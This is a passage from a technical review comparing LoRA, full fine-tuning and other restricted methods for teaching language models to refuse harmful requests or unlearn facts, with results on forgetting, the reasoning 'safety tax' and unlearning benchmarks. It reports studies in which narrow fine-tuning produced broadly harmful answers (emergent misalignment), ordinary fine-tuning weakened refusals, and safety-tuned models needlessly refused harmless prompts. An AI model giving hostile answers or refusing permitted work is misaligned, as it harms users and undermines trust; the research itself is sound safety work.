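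Fine-tuning can also improve performance outside its training data more often than it causes forgetting. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) applied LoRA to nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used four tests, each in 11 languages. After training a model on one test in one language, they measured the change on every other combination of test and language. Scores rose by 0.89 percentage points on average, and about 60% of them improved.

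Some scores fell despite the average result. When both the test and the language differed from those in training, 9.5% of scores fell by at least one point, and when only the test differed, 11.4% did. Scores on the truthfulness test were the most easily harmed. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained for at most three passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which probably limited the damage. In the experiments of Biderman and colleagues, forgetting tended to worsen as training went on. Suppression datasets are usually small and need only brief training, so the milder result from Dymkiewicz and colleagues may be the better guide to what happens in suppression. However, their study had no full-tuning condition, so it does not show whether the damage was milder because they used LoRA.

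### Evidence on bias terms and gains

None of these studies of forgetting includes bias-only tuning or normalisation-layer tuning. The most direct evidence on bias-only tuning is Ploner and Akbik's experiment with RoBERTa, in which it damaged word prediction about twice as much as full tuning did. But RoBERTa is only one model, and an older one that has bias terms. There seems to be no comparable measurement for tuning the normalisation gains of a current language model.

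The explanations for LoRA's side effects don't transfer easily to bias-only or normalisation-layer tuning either. Changing a bias leaves the weight matrix unchanged, so it cannot create new singular directions in that matrix. By that measure bias-only tuning would look harmless, even though changing a bias shifts the layer's output on every prompt. Changing a normalisation gain rescales the columns of the matrix, which can alter its singular directions, but it is an open question how often this creates new ones in practice.

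Fisher information would be a fairer measure because it applies to any parameter. Researchers could compute it on ordinary text for the gains of a model such as Llama, for newly added biases and for LoRA's matrices. That would show how much drift each regime causes for a given improvement on the training task, at least for small updates. The gains may be sensitive, since each one affects every matrix that reads from its normalisation layer.

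### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour far outside the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model did not.

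Even a very small update can change behaviour it was not trained on. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to produce broad misalignment, and full tuning produced it too.

A rank-1 update can move a layer's output along only one direction, but later layers may use that direction on many kinds of prompt. If it corresponds to something general, such as a tendency to cause harm, training a few thousand parameters can change the model's behaviour on almost any subject. A bias can shift the output along the same direction by a constant amount, so bias-only tuning may well affect untrained behaviour in the same way. The rank-1 result does not show this directly, because a LoRA update, unlike a bias, depends on the input.

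For suppression, the spread could help or harm. A developer who trains a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request may also want it to refuse related requests, but not to become more cautious about all medical or chemical questions. The number of trained parameters does not determine which of these happens.

### Losing refusals through harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when nobody intends harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fully tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. These models are now old, and the figures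 may not hold for newer ones.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares several restricted methods across 235 tuned versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. LoRA and (IA)³, which rescales keys, values and hidden units, tended to raise safety scores. Two methods that train an artificial prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged generally lowered the scores. The model family also made a large difference, and safety declined most steeply in Gemma.

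The (IA)³ result is the closest available evidence on gains, because (IA)³ and gain tuning both multiply activations by learned scales. But they act at different places in the network, and (IA)³ can rescale the attention values without changing the queries and keys. The comparison includes neither full tuning nor bias-only tuning, and its models, data and tests all differ from those behind the Llama 2 result, so the two results together do not show that LoRA protects refusals better than full tuning.

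Other suppressed behaviours can return in a similar way. In one experiment by Jung and colleagues, LoRA training on programming exercises slightly increased a model's preference for stereotyped sentences, which it had originally preferred in 64.9% of cases. Training on randomly chosen exercises raised this by 0.5 points, about as much as the spread between runs, and other ways of choosing the exercises raised it by about one point. Training on randomly chosen medical examples had a larger effect, lowering the model's score on a truthfulness test by 6.9 points. Both results come from low-rank updates to the attention matrices alone, so even a small update on harmless data can shift behaviour a developer wanted to keep.

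## Does LoRA teach refusal at a lower cost to reasoning than full tuning?

In most published comparisons, LoRA teaches refusal with less loss of reasoning accuracy than full tuning, often by a wide margin. But the main experiment on reasoning models probably exaggerates LoRA's advantage, because it used the same learning rate for both methods. Some of the apparent loss under full tuning also comes from the model refusing harmless questions that it could still answer correctly.

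### The safety tax

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. This training can weaken its refusals, so developers often train it again to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lose in this further training.

The experiment used full tuning on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, with 1,000 harmful questions, five passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.00005. There were two training datasets: DirectRefusal, in which every answer consists of a short fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the answers contain long chains of thought. The reasoning score below is the average accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and further mathematics problems (MATH-500). The last column is the share of 1,000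 new harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers but lowered reasoning by 31 points, to below its level before the model had learned to reason. SafeChain lowered it by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it more formally as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if there is no drop.

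Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. One of them, LIMO32B, also lost 8 points after SafeChain, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Safety tuning can evidently reduce reasoning accuracy without suppressing harmful answers.

The dataset may have caused much of the loss. Every DirectRefusal example teaches the model to think briefly and stop, and a model that did the same on competition mathematics would do badly even if it had forgotten nothing. All these experiments used full tuning, so they do not show whether another tuning method would have avoided the loss.

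### Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiment

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) compared full tuning and LoRA on DirectRefusal. They used three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning the models learned to reason from its outputs. Two derive from Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one from Llama (8 billion). Full tuning ran for five passes over the data and LoRA for ten. By default, LoRA had rank 1 and covered only the MLP matrices.

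They tested the model after every pass, which gives a trade-off curve for each regime. The safety score is the share of 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT that got a safe answer, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3. BeaverTails was a second safety test. For reasoning, they used AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, with eight answers per question.

The fully tuned models became safe but lost much of their reasoning accuracy, while some LoRA versions scored high on both. With the 7B model, the best LoRA versions beat the original on every reasoning test, and their safety scores averaged about 0.03 below full tuning, a difference of roughly 9 of the 310 requests. With the 14B model, LoRA was about as safe as full tuning and lost a small but consistent amount of reasoning accuracy. The pattern was the same with BeaverTails. Xue and Mirzasoleiman published these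 results as plots without tables, so most of the gaps are hard to measure exactly.

Refusal training probably did not make the 7B model better at mathematics. LoRA's best version was chosen from ten saved versions and full tuning's from five, so LoRA had more chances of a lucky score. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. Choosing the best version could explain a small lead over the original model, but is unlikely to explain the large gap between LoRA and full tuning.

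### How small can the update be?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the LoRA rank on the 14B model. Reasoning declined as the rank rose, though only slightly between ranks 1 and 8. Safety fell noticeably between ranks 4 and 64, but full tuning was safer than rank 64. Rank 1 had the best curve for the trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME, and nearly the best on GPQA.

The scaling constant $\alpha$ was fixed at 16 for all ranks. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that a fixed $\alpha$ caused more forgetting than one that grew with the rank, so this setting may explain part of the poor result at rank 64.

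Two further tests narrowed down where the update is needed. Adding LoRA to the attention matrices brought little benefit over applying it to the MLP alone. In these models, the MLP expands the vector with two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection. It applies a non-linear function to the gate projection's output, multiplies the two outputs entry by entry, and contracts the result with a down projection. LoRA on the up projection alone did about as well as LoRA on the whole MLP, and better on the programming tests. LoRA on the gate or down projection alone did worse. In the 14B model, applying LoRA only to layers 17 to 32 gave a better trade-off than applying it only to the early or late layers, and did almost as well as applying it to all layers.

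Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not establish why the up projection works so well. One possible reason is that the gate, which stays frozen in this case, already opens different hidden units for different prompts. A change to the up projection affects the output only through open units, which may help confine its effect to certain prompts.

Given these results, LoRA may be able to teach refusal with as few trained parameters as normalisation-layer tuning. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, rank-1 LoRA on the up projections trains 589,824 parameters, less than half the number of added bias terms. Applied to only 14 of the 32 blocks, it would train 258,048, slightly fewer than the model's 266,240 normalisation gains. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained neither gains nor biases, so their results don't show whether either could teach refusal equally well.

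A small update may be enough because, according to earlier findings, a single direction in a model's activations controls much of its refusal behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* offers a complementary explanation, that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them. In its experiments, LoRA adapters on a few layers restored refusals in four reasoning models without hurting their reasoning. If the masking explanation is right, teaching a behaviour the model never had might need a larger update.

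### Why might a low rank protect reasoning?

Full tuning changes the weights in many more directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this by the stable rank of the update,

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. An update with $k$ equally strong directions has a stable rank of $k$, and one with a single dominant direction has a stable rank close to 1. For the fully tuned 14B model it was about 40 to 100 in most layers. They conjecture that most of these directions are unnecessary for refusal and interfere with reasoning. The measurement is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, because the extra directions could also be harmless.

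They support the conjecture with a theory of a single linear layer. In this theory, a task's inputs consist of a signal, which lies in the task's own subspace $V$, and noise, which lies outside it. The correct output is the signal multiplied by a matrix $\Theta$. A layer with weights $W$ then has the expected loss

$$L(W) = s^2 \lVert P_V (W - \Theta)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert P_{V^\perp} W\rVert^2.$$

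$P_V$ keeps the part of the weights that responds to inputs in $V$, and $P_{V^\perp}$ keeps the rest. The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set the strengths of the signal and the noise. The first term is the error on the signal, and the second penalises every weight that responds to noise.

Suppose reasoning is the base task, refusal is the new task, and their subspaces are perpendicular. The layer starts with the ideal weights for reasoning, $\Theta_{\text{base}}$. Let $C$ be the reasoning loss of a layer that always outputs zero.

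During refusal training, everything in the reasoning subspace counts as noise, so the best weights there are zero. Full tuning, run until it converges, teaches the layer to refuse but also sets all of these weights to zero, which raises the loss on reasoning to at least $C$.

LoRA can't do this much damage, because it runs out of rank. Suppose refusal needs rank $r_{\text{ft}}$ and LoRA has rank $r$. If the noise is weak enough, the best update spends $r_{\text{ft}}$ directions on learning refusal. Only the surplus, $r - r_{\text{ft}}$, is available for deleting reasoning weights, and it deletes the strongest ones first. Apart from terms that become negligible, the loss on reasoning is

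$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{ft}}}{d_{\text{base}}},$$

where $d_{\text{base}}$ is the intrinsic dimension of the reasoning task, calculated from $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ in the same way as the stable rank. With a surplus of 3, such as rank-4 LoRA for a rank-1 task, the bound is about $0.19C$ if the intrinsic dimension is 15.5 and $0.025C$ if it is 118.5. With no surplus there is no damage. A rank below what refusal needs leaves part of the refusal task unlearned.

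In theory, LoRA helps most when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex, which plausibly describes refusal and reasoning. This agrees with the finding that reasoning declines as the rank rises, but not with the finding on safety. At the theoretical optimum, a higher rank can never make LoRA worse at refusal, yet in the experiment rank 64 was less safe than rank 4. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to train. If so, the trained models were not at that optimum.

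### What if training stops early?

Full tuning destroys the layer's reasoning only if training runs to convergence. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's analysis, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error in the refusal weights by $1 - 2\eta s^2$ and the reasoning weights by $1 - 2\eta\sigma^2$. If the signal $s$ is much stronger than the noise $\sigma$, the layer learns refusal long before it loses its reasoning.

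If $s^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the factors are 0.9 and 0.999, and the loss on reasoning after $t$ steps is about $C(1 - 0.999^t)^2$.

| Steps of full tuning | Refusal still to be learned | Reasoning weights left | Loss on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% | $0.002C$ |
| 1,000 | almost none | 37% | $0.40C$ |
| 5,000 | almost none | 0.7% | $0.99C$ |

After 50 steps, full tuning has learned refusal almost completely and has damaged reasoning less than either bound for LoRA, so in this example LoRA's advantage comes entirely from training for too long.

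Adding retain data would have a similar effect. If reasoning examples with the same signal strength made up half of the loss, full tuning would keep 99% of the reasoning weights even at convergence, because the small gain from removing them would no longer outweigh the added error on reasoning. Developers often mix ordinary examples into safety training, so the theory's setting, which leaves them out, is harder on full tuning than much real safety training is.

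Assuming perpendicular subspaces makes both regimes look better than they would with real requests. Requests for chemical weapons overlap with ordinary chemistry questions, so learning to refuse those requests also changes the answers to ordinary questions, even with no surplus rank. The same happened with the overlapping input in the earlier worked example.

Real training lies somewhere between these cases. The fully tuned s1.1-32B still solved 48.8% of MATH-500, so five passes had not erased its reasoning, but they had done far more damage than early stopping does in the example. Limiting rank is also only one way to reduce the damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, which during safety training freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. This targets the interference more directly than limiting rank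 does, because RPSA selects parameters by what they do.

### Does the advantage extend to ordinary chat models?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman themselves report that LoRA lost its advantage over full tuning on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions but has no special training in reasoning.

Their theory partly explains this, since each surplus rank does more damage if the model's existing abilities have a low intrinsic dimension. But the theory still predicts a clear lead for LoRA at low ranks. With an intrinsic dimension of 15.5 and a surplus of 3, LoRA loses at most a fifth of what full tuning loses. Something else must explain why the lead vanishes, possibly that full tuning had not converged and so had done little harm.

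LoRA's advantage also holds in models without reasoning training. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full tuning on four ordinary chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained each model on about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) paired with safe answers. For full tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 ordinary instructions. "Successful attacks" is the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of new jailbreak prompts, and "knowledge" is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

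| Model and training | Successful attacks | MATH-500 | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 40.1% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Full tuning, refusals only | 0.1% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Full tuning, refusals and ordinary data | 16.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.8% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, original | 18.3% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| Full tuning, refusals only | 0.1% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
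| Full tuning, refusals and ordinary data | 15.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.5% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

Some of these comparisons are between methods that did not suppress the behaviour equally. On Qwen, full tuning on refusals alone lowered the mathematics score by 11 points but blocked almost every attack, while LoRA let about one in thirteen through. Gentler full tuning might have lowered the score less while matching LoRA's level of suppression.

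Llama is a better test because it blocked nearly all attacks after either LoRA or full tuning. Its mathematics score fell by 0.2 points with LoRA and 13.2 with full tuning. These two models and Qwen2.5-14B also blocked more attacks and solved more mathematics problems after LoRA than after full tuning with mixed data. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, blocked more attacks after LoRA but solved slightly fewer mathematics problems (12.6% against 14.4%).

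The mixed-data results also fit the linear theory poorly. Adding ordinary examples raised the rate of successful attacks from almost zero to around 15%, but it should hardly have affected refusal if refusal and ordinary tasks occupied perpendicular subspaces. This suggests that the two interfere with each other in real models.

LoRA's lead was smaller with preference training (DPO). When Qwen2.5-14B was trained on safety data alone, full tuning and LoRA both left it at 74.0% in mathematics, and fewer attacks succeeded after full tuning (12.1%) than after LoRA (17.4%). However, full tuning lowered the knowledge score by 6.7 points, compared with 0.2 for LoRA.

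Mou and colleagues also added new jailbreaks in three successive rounds. After the third, Llama with LoRA had lost 0.8 points on knowledge and let 1.5% of attacks through. With full tuning, it had lost 9.8 points and let 8.7% through. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot faster than full tuning when learning successive tasks, which seems to conflict with this result. However, Mou and colleagues taught refusal in every round, so each round had little to undo from the one before. Their comparison is also uneven, because they trained LoRA on supervised refusals but used DPO for full tuning.

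The loss in performance is small partly because the training target is refusal. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA on 4,000 finance or programming examples, Llama's general performance fell more than it did after refusal training. They also found that very low ranks did slightly more damage to general performance and that the 14B model did best at rank 16, which differs somewhat from Xue and Mirzasoleiman's findings.

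### Do the updates avoid the original weights?

Both groups looked for an explanation in the directions of the weight updates. In most types of matrix in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 14B model, LoRA's update overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full tuning's update did.

They then removed the overlap by deleting the part of LoRA's update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of each original matrix. This weakened refusal, so they scaled up the rest of the update. The resulting trade-off was better on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on MBPP and slightly worse on HumanEval. If overlap were the main cause of the safety tax, removing it should have helped more consistently.

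Mou and colleagues found a larger difference. They took the eight strongest input directions of each update and of each original matrix and calculated the largest cosine between the two sets. This cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a separate subspace.

That conclusion is too strong, because LoRA's low value may mean only that its directions are unrelated to the strongest original ones. Two random sets of eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a largest cosine of about 0.04. Thousands of weaker directions also contribute to the model's abilities.

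Their measurements of internal activations are more informative. LoRA shifted the model's activations less than full tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. LoRA's update was therefore more selective, which is what a developer wants from refusal training, but the reason is still unclear.

### One learning rate for both regimes

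Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 in all their experiments, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full tuning.

Mou and colleagues set the learning rates separately, at 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full tuning, and warn that too high a rate in full tuning tends to cause severe forgetting. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005 for both, which is 5 times Mou's rate for LoRA and 50 times Mou's rate for full tuning. Huang and colleagues used the same rate as Xue and Mirzasoleiman when they measured the safety tax. The right rate may vary between these studies because their models and data differ, but the high rate probably caused at least some of the damage to reasoning.

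Even at the lower learning rate that Mou and colleagues used for full tuning, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 points in mathematics. Neither group reports complete trade-off curves across several learning rates for each regime, which would be needed to measure how much of LoRA's lead is due to its low rank.

### Lost reasoning or needless refusals?

A model can fail a reasoning test because it can't solve the problems or because it refuses to try. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for needless refusals, but their programming experiments suggest that the fully tuned model could still program even when it refused to. The standard software for HumanEval and MBPP begins each of the model's answers with a sentence saying that a working program follows. They removed this sentence because it forced the fully tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. They suspect that the sentence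 explains why an earlier study found high accuracy in a fully tuned model.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion. After full tuning on refusals alone, it scored 9.3% on the knowledge exam. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so lost knowledge can't account for the whole drop. The model still solved 66.3% of HumanEval problems, down from 68.6% before tuning. Mou and colleagues read answers from such models and found that the models often refused harmless instructions.

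Part of the safety tax therefore comes from models refusing harmless prompts. These refusals still make a model less useful, but a developer can reduce them by adding harmless prompts with normal answers to the training data, whereas lost reasoning would have to be taught again. In Mou and colleagues' experiment, adding ordinary data raised Llama's knowledge score to 63.4%, above where it started, and reversed most of its loss in mathematics. Qwen's mathematics score barely changed, so refusal may not fully explain its loss.

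There is little evidence on whether LoRA leads to fewer needless refusals than full tuning at equal suppression. The closest evidence comes from Alderete and colleagues' prompt classifiers, which were tested on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The encoder wrongly flagged 37.9% of these prompts after LoRA and 27.1% after full tuning. The text-generating model flagged 66.0% after LoRA and 45.7% after full tuning when it gave one-word verdicts, but 29.1% and 34.2% when it also learned to give a reason. The standard deviation between training runs ranged from 9 to 20 percentage points, so a comparison of refusals based on one run per method could easily favour either one.

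## Does LoRA remove facts with less damage to neighbouring knowledge?

LoRA usually damages neighbouring knowledge less than full tuning does, but it usually removes less of the target knowledge too. Much of its advantage disappears when researchers balance forgetting and retention well during training, and full tuning sometimes performs better.

The behaviour to suppress here is answering questions using certain facts. This may require a more selective update than training a model to refuse harmful requests, because questions about two singers' birthplaces can differ only in the singer's name.

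### Forgetting real people and places

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two regimes on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. They chose 250 subjects that the model knew, including people, landmarks and films, and trained it to stop answering questions about them. They then tested it on those questions and on questions about 500 related subjects that it was meant to remember.

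The experiments used four training objectives. Gradient ascent raises the loss on true passages about the subjects, and NPO also makes those passages less probable. DPO trains the model to prefer passages with altered facts to the true ones. Refusal training teaches the model to reply with something like "I don't know". The table shows accuracy when both training and testing used only text.

| Objective | Target facts, full tuning | Target facts, LoRA | Neighbouring facts, full tuning | Neighbouring facts, LoRA |
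|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 71.4% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 68.5% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 62.0% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 75.4% |

The pattern was the same when training or testing used images. Across all combinations, full tuning left accuracy on the target facts 3.8 to 13.2 points lower than LoRA did, and accuracy on neighbouring facts 5.3 to 9.1 points lower.

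Liu, Chen and colleagues call these runs matched because each pair used the same objective and data. But the runs in each pair differed in how many parameters were trained, since LoRA had rank 32, and in how much the model forgot. The researchers chose a learning rate for each objective and model. If LoRA and full tuning used the same rate, LoRA may simply have been undertrained.

With NPO, full tuning lowered scores by 35.3 points on target facts and 14.9 on neighbouring facts, while LoRA lowered them by 23.1 and 8.5. As a rough comparison, if full tuning were weakened until it lowered target scores by only 23.1 points, and the damage to neighbouring facts shrank in proportion, that damage would be 9.8 points, only 1.3 more than LoRA's. The same calculation for all 16 pairs of runs gives differences from 0.7 points in full tuning's favour to 3.3 points in LoRA's.

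Even this comparison may be too favourable to LoRA. Chew and colleagues' result on forgetting suggests that damage grows faster than forgetting. If so, weaker full tuning would do less damage than the proportional estimate.

A few runs reached nearly equal forgetting, but with different objectives. When the model was trained on text and tested with images, LoRA with NPO scored 75.4% on target facts and 75.5% on neighbouring ones, while full tuning with DPO scored 75.8% and 72.9%. LoRA's 2.6-point lead on neighbouring facts could come from the objective.

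The training data also contained no examples of facts to keep, so the loss did not penalise damage to neighbouring facts. Most unlearning methods include such examples, which can change the result.

### Forgetting invented authors

TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and keep the rest. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also train a comparison model that has never seen the forgotten ones.

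Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, used TOFU to compare two ways of combining the forget loss with the retain loss. The usual way is to add the two losses at every step. The other is to take separate steps, here one forget step for every five retain steps. They tried both on Llama 2 7B, with full tuning and with rank-8 LoRA, training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors.

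The forgetting score in the table averages how far the answers are from the true ones and how closely they resemble the intended refusals. Retained ability measures how well the model still answers other questions. Both are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Losses | Regime | Forgetting at 1%, 5%, 10% | Retained ability at 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Full tuning | 72.7, 74.4, 74.7 | 38.6, 55.6, 57.2 |
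| Added | LoRA | 66.6, 69.4, 66.1 | 73.1, 68.8, 64.9 |
| Alternating | Full tuning | 74.2, 73.0, 71.2 | 73.9, 73.9, 74.0 |
| Alternating | LoRA | 69.0, 65.6, 57.8 | 74.6, 70.5, 66.1 |

When the losses were added together, LoRA preserved far more ability than full tuning, especially with the smallest forget set. When the losses alternated, full tuning forgot more than LoRA at every forget-set size and retained more at 5% and 10%. Full tuning's average of the two scores was higher than LoRA's by about 2 points at 1%, 5 points at 5% and 11 points at 10%.

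The same experiments also compare full tuning and LoRA at nearly equal forgetting, using a single objective that spreads the model's probability evenly over possible next tokens instead of teaching a refusal. With 1% of the authors to forget and the losses added, full tuning scored 95.9 on forgetting and 59.7 on retained ability, and LoRA scored 96.1 and 73.9. When the losses alternated, full tuning scored 97.3 and 74.9, and LoRA scored 95.8 and 76.0. Alternating the losses reduced LoRA's lead in retained ability from 14 points to 1, mainly by improving full tuning.

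Another comparison, on a model that reads images and text, fits this pattern. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), full tuning on "I don't know" answers reduced scores on the retained material to around 0.1 or below, whereas LoRA kept them above 0.5. LoRA seems safer when the training procedure does little to protect what the model should keep.

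LoRA falls further behind as the forget set grows. Zhong and colleagues argue that a low-rank update has too little freedom to encode the larger change. That may be right, but the number of parameters is unlikely to be the obstacle. The 10% forget set has only 400 questions with short answers, and by Thinking Machines Lab's rough estimate, even rank-1 LoRA on one matrix per block could store that much.

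Undertraining is another possible cause. Every run had 300 steps, so each fact to be forgotten appeared less often when there were more of them. The listed learning rate, 0.00001, is low for LoRA if the LoRA runs used it too. LoRA's lower retained ability doesn't rule out undertraining, because a model might first learn to answer "I don't know" about every author and only later learn to tell the authors apart.

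### Why an unlimited forget loss can make weights explode

Raising the loss on a forget set can also destabilise training, and LoRA's low rank does not prevent this. In *Stable Forgetting* (2025), Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues explain the instability by comparing this kind of training with ordinary training.

A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$. If $y$ is the token to be forgotten, the ordinary loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient with respect to the logits is

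$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. In ordinary training, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks to zero, so learning slows down by itself. In unlearning by gradient ascent, $p_y$ approaches 0 and the gradient's entry for $y$ approaches −1. The push on the logits therefore never fades.

The logits can also keep moving indefinitely. With only two possible tokens, lowering $p_y$ to 1% requires a gap of 4.6 between their logits, lowering it to 0.01% requires 9.2, and lowering it to 0.0001% requires 13.8. The model produces the logits by multiplying its last internal vector $a$ by a weight matrix. If $a$ stays bounded, the weights must grow without limit, and if $a$ grows instead, so does the weight gradient, $(p - e_y)a^{\top}$. Garg and colleagues prove both cases for a plain multilayer network and show that the instability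 can spread to earlier layers.

LoRA limits the number of directions an update can use but not its size, so even a rank-1 product $BA$ can become arbitrarily large. In an experiment on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, gradients under rank-4 LoRA reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps, even though the loss also included a retain term.

The theorem does not apply exactly to LoRA on most current models, because these models normalise the last internal vector before computing the logits. If the final gains and the output matrix stay frozen, both the logits and the loss are bounded. But the bound may be far too high to be useful, and the experiment shows that weights and gradients inside the network can still grow very large. The measurements are therefore better evidence of the problem than the theorem is.

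### Bounding the low-rank update

Garg and colleagues prevent this growth by passing every entry of the LoRA update in the MLP through a bounded function, such as a sine:

$$W = W_0 + \sin(\omega BA).$$

The constant $\omega$ sets the frequency of the sine, which keeps every entry of the update between −1 and 1, however large $A$ and $B$ become. This limit is loose, since a 4,096 × 4,096 update could still have a norm of 4,096. In the experiment, though, it kept gradients between about 10 and 100.

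The method was tested on TOFU, with 10% of the authors in the dataset to be forgotten. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the tuned model with one trained without data on those authors. A value near zero means the test easily distinguishes the two models.

| Method on Phi-1.5 | Forget quality | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $1.2 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.52 |
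| Ascent with retain term, full tuning | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.36 |
| Ascent with retain term, LoRA | $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.28 |
| Ascent with retain term, sine-bounded LoRA | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Even probabilities with retain term, ordinary LoRA | 0.79 | 0.52 |

With the unbounded loss, ordinary LoRA did worse than full tuning on both measures. It also did more damage on another benchmark, where the aim was to stop GPT-Neo from reproducing passages of its training text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, fell from 11.5 to 10.8 with full tuning but rose to 31.8 with LoRA. So although LoRA usually preserves abilities better than full tuning, it can do worse when the loss is unstable.

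The sine solved the problem on TOFU, but ordinary LoRA with a better loss nearly solved it too. That loss, used in the last row of the table, evens out the model's probabilities. It has a natural end point, so it doesn't reward ever larger weights. Many of the baseline figures come from earlier papers, which makes small differences unreliable, but the gap between bounded and unbounded training is very large.

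The success of the sine is also weak evidence that low rank itself helps, because applying a sine to each entry of a low-rank matrix generally produces a matrix of much higher rank. The bounded update therefore has as few trainable parameters as LoRA but is not confined to a few directions.

Garg and colleagues argue that their method doesn't suit full tuning, because applying a sine to the original weights would destroy the knowledge stored in them. But a developer could freeze the original matrix and apply the sine to a full-rank addition. The experiments don't include that version, so they don't separate the benefit of the bound from that of training fewer parameters.

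### Steering the update away from retained knowledge

Ordinary LoRA starts from random directions and relies on the loss to find useful ones. In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) instead choose the starting directions from the model's activations.

They first run some forget and retain examples through the original model and record each layer's outputs. For each set they compute a matrix of average products, $C_f$ for the forget examples and $C_r$ for the retain examples, which shows how strongly the outputs vary along each direction. They then take the difference

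$$C = (1-\beta)\,C_f - \beta\,C_r,$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of sparing the retain examples. The leading eigenvectors of $C$ are directions in which forget examples produce strong outputs and retain examples produce weak ones. LoRA starts from these directions.

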